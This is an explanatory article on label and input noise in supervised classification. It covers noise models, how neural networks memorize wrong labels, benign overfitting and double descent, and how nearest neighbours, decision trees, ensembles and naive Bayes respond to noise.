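# How classifiers overfit to noisy labels and inputs, and how noise-tolerant learning is evaluated

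## Noisy labels, noisy inputs and overfitting

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "healthy" or "ill" for a patient's readings. In supervised classification, a learning algorithm builds the classifier from examples whose class is already given, called the label. Some labels are wrong, because people misjudge pictures and search engines return the wrong ones. The inputs can be wrong too, as when a sensor drifts or a clerk mistypes a figure. A flexible learning algorithm can fit these errors as if they were part of the real pattern, and the resulting classifier does worse on new cases than its training results suggest. Research on noise-tolerant learning studies how this happens, how to prevent it, and how to evaluate a remedy when the test data may also contain errors.

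### Classifiers, risk and overfitting

X denotes an input and Y its class, one of K possibilities. The input is usually a list of numbers called features, such as pixel brightnesses, or age and blood pressure. Practitioners split their labelled examples into three sets. The algorithm fits the classifier to the training set. Practitioners keep the validation set out of the fitting and use it to make choices such as when to stop training. At the end, they use the test set to estimate how well the finished classifier will do on new examples. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls splitting the data the one simple trick that the whole field depends on.

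What the test set estimates is the risk, or expected error: R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y), the probability that classifier f gives the wrong class for a randomly drawn example. Accuracy is one minus the risk. No rule has a lower risk than the Bayes classifier, which answers with the most probable class at every input:

f*(x) = the class j that maximizes P(Y = j | X = x).

Even the Bayes classifier can err. If 70% of patients with certain readings are ill, the best prediction for those readings is "ill", which is wrong for the other 30%. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real problem, so the Bayes classifier serves as a theoretical benchmark. The gap between a classifier's risk and the Bayes risk is its excess risk.

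Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training set that do not recur in new data. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training example with its label. It reproduces every training label, including any wrong ones, but gives no useful prediction for any other input. Memorization means fitting individual wrong labels that no general rule would predict. A classifier can memorize part of its training set while learning a sound rule from the rest.

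### Wrong labels

The clean label Y is an example's correct class, and the noisy label Ỹ is the one the dataset records. The algorithm trains on pairs of X and Ỹ, but the goal is a low risk with respect to Y. A classifier therefore has a clean accuracy, measured against Y, and a noisy accuracy, measured against Ỹ. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) illustrates the difference with eight web images labelled "chihuahua", four of which show muffins. A classifier that tells the dogs from the muffins perfectly has a clean accuracy of 100% and a noisy accuracy of 50%.

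The noise rate η is the share of examples whose recorded label is wrong. A fuller description needs the transition matrix T, whose entry (i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i ends up recorded as class j. Each row therefore sums to one. In the most general case the matrix changes with the input, and Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, write the link between clean and noisy class probabilities as

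P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ P(Y = i | x) · Tᵢⱼ(x).

Some papers, including Toner and Storkey's, put the true classes in the columns instead, so readers have to check a matrix's orientation before copying it. Practitioners rarely know T, so they usually have to estimate it.

Under symmetric noise, wrong labels spread evenly over all the other classes. The diagonal entries are 1 − η and every other entry is η/(K − 1). With three classes and η = 0.3:

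| True class | Recorded cat | Recorded dog | Recorded horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Horse | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

"Symmetric" noise has a second meaning, which changes the noise rate. *Noise Models in Classification* (Sáez, 2022) reviews 72 methods for adding noise to data and finds the term also used for redrawing labels from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, redrawing 40% of the labels makes only 36% of all labels wrong, because a tenth of the redraws land on the true class. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) still mixes the two meanings, describing the redrawing procedure in words but giving the formula for the other procedure. Here η is the fraction of labels that are actually wrong.

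Under asymmetric noise, the chance and direction of an error depend on the true class. Annotators might often take cats for dogs, sometimes take dogs for cats, and never mistake a horse:

| True class | Recorded cat | Recorded dog | Recorded horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Experimenters commonly use two special cases of label noise. In one, some examples of each class are given the label of the next class on the list. In the other, the classes are paired, and examples of each class are given the other's label at the same rate.

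Instance-dependent noise goes a step further, because the chance of an error depends on the example itself. No single matrix describes it; each input has its own. For two photographs, one sharp and one dark and blurred, the matrices might be:

| Photograph and true class | Recorded cat | Recorded dog | Recorded horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, cat | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sharp, dog | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
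| Sharp, horse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blurred, cat | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Blurred, dog | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Blurred, horse | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Older statistical papers use other names for much the same division. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) calls noise "completely at random" when errors depend on neither the true class nor the features, "at random" when they depend only on the true class, and "not at random" when they depend on the features as well.

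How much harm noise can do turns largely on whether it changes the best answer. Noise is class-preserving when, at every input, the most likely recorded label is still the most likely true label. The Bayes classifier for the noisy data is then also the Bayes classifier for the clean data. For symmetric noise the condition is easy to check. Putting the symmetric matrix into the formula above gives

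P(Ỹ = j | x) = η/(K − 1) + P(Y = j | x) · (1 − ηK/(K − 1)).

Symmetric noise shrinks and shifts all class probabilities in the same way, so their order stays the same as long as the factor in brackets is positive, which means η < (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, symmetric noise is class-preserving at any rate below 90%. Asymmetric noise has no such guarantee. In Toner and Storkey's example, wolves in an animal dataset are labelled "dog" more often than "wolf", so the most likely recorded label for a wolf is wrong, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

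Some real datasets break the condition that the correct label must be the most common one in each class. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to relabel CIFAR-100, a standard set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and the most common answer for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was a wrong class. The correct label can still be the most common when most labels are wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports that one class of Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs, has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. The correct label would still be the most common if those errors were spread evenly over the other 13 classes, but not if most of them went to one class.

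A transition matrix also assumes that every example truly belongs to one of the listed classes. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes closed-set from open-set noise using a dataset with two classes, jasmine and cat. A cat labelled "jasmine" is closed-set noise because its true class is on the list. A zoo map labelled "cat" is open-set noise because neither label would be right. The true class of an open-set example has no row in the matrix, and methods that try to restore the true label cannot correct the example because none of the available labels fits.

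### Corrupted inputs

Input noise corrupts the features but leaves the label correct. Older papers call it attribute noise, and it has received much less attention than label noise. Of the methods for adding noise in Sáez's review, three quarters add it only to labels and 22% only to features. Most experiments use one of three forms of input noise.

The crudest way to add noise to inputs is random replacement. SCI2S, a data-mining research group, describes the usual procedure in its guide *Noisy Data in Data Mining*. For each feature, researchers choose x% of the examples and replace each one's value with a random value from that feature's range. A blood pressure of 120 might become any value between the lowest and highest in the data.

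Gaussian noise corrupts values less severely. The experimenter adds a random amount to each chosen value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation set as a fraction of the feature's range. SCI2S uses a fifth, so a feature that runs from 0 to 100 gets a standard deviation of 20, and about a third of the corrupted values move by more than 20 points. Some experimenters apply this noise to every example, to imitate an instrument that is always slightly off.

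Values can also be missing. The learning algorithm can detect a missing value and treat it separately, whereas a replaced or shifted value looks like any other.

An input noise rate is not comparable with a label noise rate, because an input noise rate is usually the fraction of feature values that are wrong, not the fraction of examples. If each of 20 features has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 88% of examples contain at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰).

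### Where the errors come from

Crowd work is the best-measured source of label noise. Wei and colleagues had three workers relabel each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes such as cat, truck and ship, and paid three cents per batch of ten images. The three sets of labels had error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6%. Majority voting reduced the error rate to 9.0%. On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image, 40.2% of the labels were wrong. These rates are probably higher than the same workers would produce on full-size photographs, because images 32 pixels wide are hard to make out.

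The errors were also unevenly spread. If the three workers had erred independently and equally often on every CIFAR-10 image, about 44% of the images would have had at least one wrong label. The actual figure was 40.2%, so mistakes were concentrated in certain images or classes. Wei and colleagues then tested whether the true class alone could explain the pattern, and concluded that human label noise is instance-dependent. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives a reason to expect this by treating labelling as a measurement that depends on the item, the annotator and the circumstances.

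Web search supplies far more images at far lower cost, with the query serving as the label, but it produces both closed-set and open-set errors. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) gives an estimated error rate of 38.5% for Clothing1M, a dataset collected from the web. Careful curation reduces label errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet-1k validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of the thousand classes.

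Experts also disagree about labels, sometimes because there is no clear answer. Frénay and Kabán give the example of electrocardiograms, where two specialists often mark slightly different boundaries for the same heartbeat. They also cite an estimate that around 5% of entries in real databases contain encoding errors, which don't involve judgement. Input noise comes mostly from faulty sensors, lossy transmission, irregular sampling and transcription errors.

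All these errors are accidental. Data poisoning, in which an attacker adds errors chosen to do damage, is a different problem with different defences.

### Two running examples

Two small cases make the effects of noise easier to calculate.

Example 1 has ten classes of equal size and 40% symmetric noise. Each diagonal entry of T is 0.6 and every other entry is 0.4/9, or about 0.044. With 1,000 training examples, each class has 100, of which 60 keep their correct label and 40 are spread over the nine wrong classes, four or five to each. The recorded classes stay equal in size, and 40% of the examples in each are mislabeled. The noise rate is well below the 90% limit, so the noise is class-preserving.

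Example 2 has two classes of equal size, A and B. The dataset records 40% of A as B and never mislabels B:

| True class | Recorded A | Recorded B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The overall noise rate is 20%, half that of Example 1. Of 1,000 examples, 300 are labelled A, all correctly, and 700 are labelled B, 200 of them wrongly. Whether this noise is class-preserving depends on how much the classes overlap. If an input certainly belongs to A, its recorded label is still A 60% of the time, so the best prediction is still A. If an input belongs to A with probability p, its recorded label is A with probability 0.6p, which exceeds one half only when p is above 5/6. When p is between 1/2 and 5/6, the best prediction is A, but the recorded label is more likely to be B.

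## How neural networks come to fit wrong labels

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple arithmetic, controlled by numbers called weights, and outputs one score for each class. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the scores match the recorded labels. This procedure doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones, so the order in which a network fits them depends on the combined effect of thousands of examples on the weights.

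### The pull of a badly fitted example

Let z₁, …, z_K be the network's scores for one example. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label ỹ:

L = −log p_ỹ = −z_ỹ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

To see how the loss responds to each score, differentiate with respect to zⱼ. The first term contributes −1 if j is the recorded label and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(zⱼ)/Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is pⱼ again. So

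∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − 1[j = ỹ],

the predicted probability minus the label. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the chain rule carries this same difference back to every weight. An example that the network already fits has almost no pull. A badly fitted one pulls hard.

Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 95% for "cat", 3% for "dog" and 2% for "horse". If the recorded label is "cat", the three gradients are −0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If the recorded label is "dog", they are 0.95, −0.97 and 0.02, so the largest gradient is about 19 times as large with the wrong label as with the right one.

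Early in training, the network still learns to predict the correct class, because the wrong labels are split among nine other classes. In Example 1, 60 of a class's 100 examples have the correct label, and each wrong class has only four or five. An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1. Summed over the 100 examples, the gradient of the loss with respect to the true class's score is 100 × 0.1 − 60 = −50, and for each other class it is about 10 − 4.4 = 5.6, so training raises the true class's score and lowers the rest. If the network gives all 100 examples the same probabilities, the summed gradient reaches zero when the true class has probability 0.6 and each other class has 0.044. The network then classifies all 100 correctly, including the 40 with wrong labels.

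At that point the individual pulls cancel, but each correctly labelled example still pulls with a strength of 0.4, and each mislabelled one pulls toward its wrong label with a strength of 0.96. The average loss is 1.55, and the network can lower it only by telling the examples apart, using details peculiar to each, such as a patch of background. Other examples do not share those details, so nothing cancels the pull. As the network grows more confident in the true class, the mislabelled examples pull harder relative to the correctly labelled ones. At 95% confidence, the 600 correct labels in Example 1 pull with a combined strength of about 30 and the 400 wrong ones with about 398.

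### Room for any labels, but shared patterns first

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) is the best-known demonstration of how far networks can memorize labels. It replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing their settings. A small Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes gives. With the original labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

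Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting real ones. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d features. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network. On ImageNet, a network trained with both dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small, still fitted 91% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels grew.

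In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tracked networks during training on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the rest. The researchers also measured the share of validation images that a tiny alteration would move into another class. That share rose sharply as the networks began to fit the randomized labels, a sign that the boundaries between classes were becoming more intricate.

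In another test, they trained a network for one epoch, a single pass through the data, from each of 100 random starts. With real data, the network got many images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. Some real images are easy because images of the same class share patterns, and those shared patterns add up in the gradient sums above.

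*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures when multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each unit connects to every unit of the next layer, fit wrong labels. At epoch 5, the networks predicted the correct class for 96% of the mislabelled training examples when 40% of the labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were corrupted. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, was half complete around epochs 18 to 23, and covered 96% to 98% of the wrong labels by epoch 200.

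Networks commonly learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, but the order can reverse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, a 2026 study of arithmetic tasks with label noise, found that networks memorized the noisy labels before they fitted the clean ones. It found a similar order on MNIST with a three-layer network. Both experiments used full-batch training, which averages the gradient over the whole training set before each step. The paper's explanation is that each wrongly labeled example can influence training more than a correctly labeled one.

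Wrong labels also affect some parts of a network more than others. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. They checked whether each mislabelled image's internal representation was closer to the average for its recorded class or its true class. In the first of four groups of layers, 29.0% were closer to the recorded class, compared with 99.7% in the last group.

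### High accuracy from mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported results that seem to contradict this. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small convolutional network classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. With ten random labels per correct one, a 101-layer network reached 85% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, an 18-layer network put the true class among its five best guesses for 70% of images.

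Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset's size fixed, so every random label replaced a real one, and full randomization left no relationship between images and labels to learn. The main difference in the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues is that they kept all the correct labels and added randomly labeled examples. Adding 100 random labels for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images makes about six million examples.

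The noise was also class-preserving, but barely. A tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so of every 101 labels (one clean and 100 random), about 11 are correct and 10 belong to each wrong class. The noise rate is therefore 89%, just below the 90% limit for ten classes. Averaged over random labels, the gradient for class j is pⱼ − 1/10, which pulls all ten probabilities toward equality and favours no wrong class, so only the correct labels push the model in a consistent direction.

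Rolnick and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the batch size, the number of examples whose gradients the algorithm averages before each step. Larger batches gave better accuracy under noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased. They also added 20 noisy labels per correct one and skewed them toward particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

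Their design also made memorization harder, because most of their noisy examples were repeats of the same images, and no network can fit several contradictory labels on one image. This repetition probably affected accuracy less than the number of correct labels did, since a smaller test with different images as the noisy examples gave essentially the same accuracy.

Robustness to noisy labels requires more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random labels outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one. For a training set of a given size, training on clean labels always gave better results than training on noisy ones.

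### A two-stage account

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) works out the sequence theoretically for a two-layer convolutional network with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has two patches. One holds y·μ, where μ is a fixed signal vector shared by all examples. The other holds ξ, a random Gaussian vector that carries no information about the class, like the background of a photograph. Each training label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half, which may differ between the classes.

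The network's output f is positive for class +1 and negative for class −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−ỹf)), where ỹ is the recorded label. Each example pulls on the weights with strength 1/(1 + exp(ỹf)), which is one minus the probability the network gives its recorded label, as in the cross-entropy gradient above. The proof splits the weights into a signal coefficient γ, which measures how far the network has learned μ, and a coefficient ρᵢ for each training example, which measures how far it has memorized that example's ξ. The support for the recorded label, ỹf, is approximately γ + ρᵢ if the label is right and ρᵢ − γ if it is wrong, with the coefficients averaged over the network's filters.

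In the first stage, all examples influence training with comparable strength. The correctly labelled majority increases γ, while each ρᵢ grows only from its own example. By the end of the stage, at step T₁, γ exceeds every ρᵢ. At that point the network fits all the correct labels and assigns every mislabelled example to its true class.

In the second stage, the correctly labelled examples lose most of their influence on the weight updates, while the mislabelled ones keep theirs. For a constant fraction of the training set, ρᵢ overtakes γ, and the network predicts the wrong label given in the training data. Once the training loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the smaller flip probability, or at least 5% if 10% of the labels in each class are flipped. Without label noise, the same network fits all the training examples and its test error stays small.

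The paper proves that stopping training early, at step T₁, gives a test error of at most exp(−d/(C′n)), where d is the length of a patch, n the number of training examples and C′ a constant. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n², so the bound is tiny. Also at T₁, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2, about 0.69, and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least log 2, which is the loss when the output is zero, exactly between the classes. This separation supports sample selection as well as early stopping, although nobody can compute T₁ for a real dataset.

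The dividing line at log 2 applies only with two classes. With ten classes, a network can classify an example correctly while giving its class a probability of only 30%, which is a loss of 1.2, above log 2. The theory also covers only random label flips, not instance-dependent noise, and only a network far shallower than those in use. It requires the signal to be strong enough, relative to the background and the number of examples, that the network learns it slightly faster than the background.

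The model also assumes that test inputs contain background patches from the training set with fresh noise added. This affects the second stage because whatever the network has memorized comes up again at test time. The assumption is meant to imitate backgrounds that recur in real images, but it builds some of the harm from memorization into the model.

The paper's experiments match its prediction. A VGG network, an older and deeper convolutional design, learned to tell aeroplanes from cars using training data with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the mislabelled examples first dropped, then rose gradually to 100%, and its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels.

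### When fitting the noise does little harm

A classifier can sometimes fit every wrong label in its training set and still predict new data well, which *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes as benign overfitting. Intuitively, when inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples, a model can fit each wrong label using a direction in input space that almost no new input shares. Nearly all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks need such high dimensions, as the same paper points out, and practical datasets often don't have them.

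Small changes to a model can change the conditions for benign overfitting. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, added a constant term to a linear classifier, as is routine in practice. The term introduced extra conditions for benign overfitting, which were strongest under label noise, and raised the number of dimensions needed for some kinds of data.

Recent experiments suggest that overfitting can be nearly benign in large networks trained on ordinary images. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse on new cats and dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted every car, and it declined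 little afterwards. Cars are open-set noise, which Rolnick and colleagues found less damaging than mislabelled images from the dataset's own classes, but the result also held when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then analysed a simpler classifier, a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function. Its linear part, of strength μ₁, learns the shared rule. Its nonlinear part, of strength μ⋆, provides room for individual labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, training to a perfect fit ends up raising the test error exactly when

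μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

The right-hand side is about 1.03 for ε = 0.1 and 0.83 for ε = 0.2. A classifier with too little capacity to fit labels individually has to change the shared rule to fit them, and this applies to more classifiers as the number of random labels grows. The analysis doesn't explain how a trained deep network would reach a favourable balance, which remains an open question. The finding also limits how widely the two-stage theory applies, since its second stage describes shallow networks better than large ones.

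Average accuracy can hide harm to particular groups. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied linear classifiers that could use either a reliable feature or a shortcut, such as the desert behind most photographs of camels. To fit the training data, a classifier that uses the reliable feature has to memorize only the wrong labels, a fraction η of the data. If the shortcut agrees with the true class in a fraction γ of cases, a classifier that uses it must memorize an extra fraction (1 − γ)(1 − 2η) because of the exceptions. For γ = 0.9, the extra fraction is 10% of the data without noise and 4% at η = 0.3, so noise reduces the shortcut's disadvantage. In simulations, noise raised the error much more on the minority group, where the shortcut fails, than on the majority. On real datasets, however, they found no clear evidence that methods robust to this effect did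 better than ordinary training.

### Where it hurts most: double descent

Memorizing wrong labels tends to raise test error most when a network is barely large enough to do it. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with up to 20% of the labels wrong. As the networks grew wider, test error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak sits at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network first fits the whole training set. More label noise raised the peak and, because there was more to fit, moved it toward larger networks. Without added noise, the CIFAR-10 curve only flattened, but the CIFAR-100 curve still peaked.

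Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that, at the threshold, effectively only one setting of the weights fits the data, and making it fit the wrong labels harms its predictions on all inputs. A larger network has many settings that fit, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels while still following the general rule. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) supports part of this account. In its experiments, label noise increased the networks' variance, which is how much their predictions change from one training sample to another, and this variance produced the peak.

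Wrong training labels still cause some errors in even the largest networks. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that small networks fitted mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones, whereas the largest networks confidently predicted the wrong label for inputs close to a mislabelled example.

Double descent can also happen during training. In a wide network with 20% label noise, test error fell, rose as the network neared a perfect fit, then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error never fell a second time. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found a strong effect in ResNet-18 only above about 2.5% label noise, and little or none in narrower networks.

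Practitioners cannot count on test error falling a second time. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has limited practical importance because it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and because early stopping usually removes it.

### The warning sign in the training score

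Practitioners who roughly know the noise rate can detect the fitting of wrong labels without any clean data. If a fraction η of the training labels are wrong, a classifier that always predicts the true class has a training accuracy of 1 − η, so a higher accuracy means the classifier has matched some wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization* reports that at epoch 5, before memorization began, training accuracy was close to 1 − η at all four noise levels.

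A higher score means that the network is fitting wrong labels. If it fits a fraction a of the correct labels and a fraction m of the wrong ones, its training accuracy is

A = (1 − η)·a + η·m.

Since a cannot exceed 1, m is at least (A − (1 − η))/η. A training accuracy of 75% in Example 1 means that the network has fitted at least 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the wrong labels. If it fits all the correct labels, the scores in the two running examples are:

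| Share of wrong labels fitted | Training accuracy, Example 1 (η = 0.4) | Training accuracy, Example 2 (η = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 70% | 85% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A network can memorize wrong labels and still score at or below 1 − η. In Example 1, a network that fits 80% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones also scores 60%. When classes overlap, even the best possible classifier is expected to score below 1 − η. If its clean accuracy is 90%, it scores about 54% on the noisy labels of Example 1, so memorization can begin well before the score passes 60%. An error in the estimated noise rate shifts the threshold by the same amount.

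A score above 1 − η also does not prove that the network is memorizing individual examples. In Toner and Storkey's wolf example, a network that labels every wolf a dog matches more of the labels than one that classifies wolves correctly, and it does so by learning a general rule. The score does not measure how much fitting wrong labels harms predictions on new data either. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large networks fitted every random label and still gave their best predictions on new images.

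## How trees, nearest neighbours, boosting and linear classifiers respond to wrong labels

Many practitioners still use classifiers older than deep learning, especially for tabular data such as medical records or loan applications. Some of these classifiers respond to a single wrong label by isolating the mislabelled example and reproducing its label, as a large neural network does. Others cannot isolate the example, but shift their whole decision rule to reduce the training loss on it.

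### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores the training set, finds the k examples closest to a new input, and predicts their most common label. With k = 1, it copies the label of the closest example even if that label is wrong, so it memorizes every wrong label in the training set.

Larger values of k average the errors away. Take two classes, symmetric noise at rate η, and an input whose k nearest neighbours all truly belong to its own class. The classifier gives the wrong answer when more than half of those neighbours have wrong labels, which for odd k has probability

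Σ C(k, i) · ηⁱ · (1 − η)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over all i above k/2,

where C(k, i) counts the ways to choose i neighbours out of k. For k = 3 and η = 0.2 this is 3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

| k | Clean error at η = 0.2 | Clean error at η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 21.3% |
| 101 | below 0.1% | about 2% |

Near a class boundary, the neighbours no longer share one true class. Suppose 9 of an input's 15 nearest neighbours belong to its own class and 6 to the other. With clean labels the vote is always right. With 20% noise it is wrong about 27% of the time, because a few wrong labels can change the majority. If the input sits in a small pocket with only seven examples of its class, k = 15 gives the wrong answer even with clean labels, while k = 1 may be right. More noise therefore requires a larger k, which requires more data to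 keep the neighbours close. With enough data, the method can work well despite wrong labels. *TabPFN* (2025), a study of a newer classifier discussed below, cites a proof by Cannings, Fan and Samworth that nearest neighbours can be robust to label noise.

### Decision trees

A decision tree splits the training set on one feature at a time, such as whether blood pressure is above 140. It keeps splitting the parts into smaller groups, and the final groups are called leaves. A new input gets the most common label in its leaf. A leaf with 15 examples of one true class behaves much like 15 nearest neighbours. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one label puts each wrongly labelled example in a leaf alone or with other wrongly labelled examples, so it resembles a single nearest neighbour. The tree also uses the labels to choose its splits, so it favours splits that happen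 to separate wrong labels from right ones.

Limiting a tree's depth or setting a minimum leaf size prevents some overfitting to wrong labels. Pruning removes branches after the tree has grown. C4.5, a widely used tree algorithm, prunes without held-out data. It uses a pessimistic estimate of each leaf's error rate, which is the rate at which the leaf would make that few errors or fewer only 25% of the time.

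Suppose a branch holds 16 examples of one true class, one of them mislabelled, and the tree isolates the mislabelled example with two splits, leaving leaves of 6, 1 and 9 examples. All three leaves are pure, but because they are small, C4.5 gives them pessimistic error rates of 21%, 75% and 14%, or about 3.3 expected errors in total. Without the splits, one error in 16 gives a rate of 16%, or about 2.6 expected errors. C4.5 therefore replaces the splits with a single leaf that predicts the true class. Other pruning methods use held-out examples, which can lead to wrong pruning decisions if those labels are noisy too.

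Pruning doesn't always matter much. Dietterich (1999) found in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* that pruning made a significant difference to C4.5 on 10 of 33 datasets, though he used a setting under which pruned and unpruned trees rarely differed much.

### Averaging many trees

Bagging trains many trees and combines their predictions by vote. Each tree trains on a random sample, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original training set, so on average it misses 36.8% of the examples. Random forests vary the trees further by restricting each split to a random subset of the features.

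Dietterich compared bagging with randomization and AdaBoost on nine datasets, after giving up to 20% of the examples a random wrong label. Randomization trains every tree on all the data but picks each split at random from the 20 best. AdaBoost trains trees in sequence. The table gives the number of datasets on which each method did significantly better than, significantly worse than, or about the same as a single C4.5 tree.

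| Noise rate | Bagging | Randomization | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 / 0 / 5 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 6 / 0 / 3 |
| 5% | 6 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| 10% | 5 / 0 / 4 | 4 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 0 / 2 | 5 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 6 / 0 |

Dietterich argues that bagging succeeds because a wrong label can change a tree a great deal and each tree's training sample leaves out a different set of wrong labels. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which largely cancel in the vote. Randomized trees are trained on every wrong label, and in his experiments noise did not make them more varied. He did not test this explanation directly.

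Averaging doesn't fully remove memorization. A wrong label appears in the training sets of about 63% of the trees, so if the trees are fully grown, most of them still reproduce it at that exact input. Averaging helps at nearby inputs, where the trees disagree.

Dietterich added the noise before splitting the data into training and test sets, so his test labels were noisy too. Symmetric noise in the test labels shrinks the differences between methods but should not reverse them on average.

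### Naive Bayes and linear classifiers

Naive Bayes describes each feature separately in each class, often by its mean and spread, and picks the class that makes the input most probable. One wrong label barely changes a mean. Suppose a feature averages 0 in class A and 10 in class B, and the classes are equally large. With 20% symmetric noise, the recorded classes average 2 and 8, and the midpoint between them stays at 5. With the one-sided noise in Example 2, where 40% of A is labelled B, the recorded averages are 0 and about 7.1, and the midpoint drops to about 3.6.

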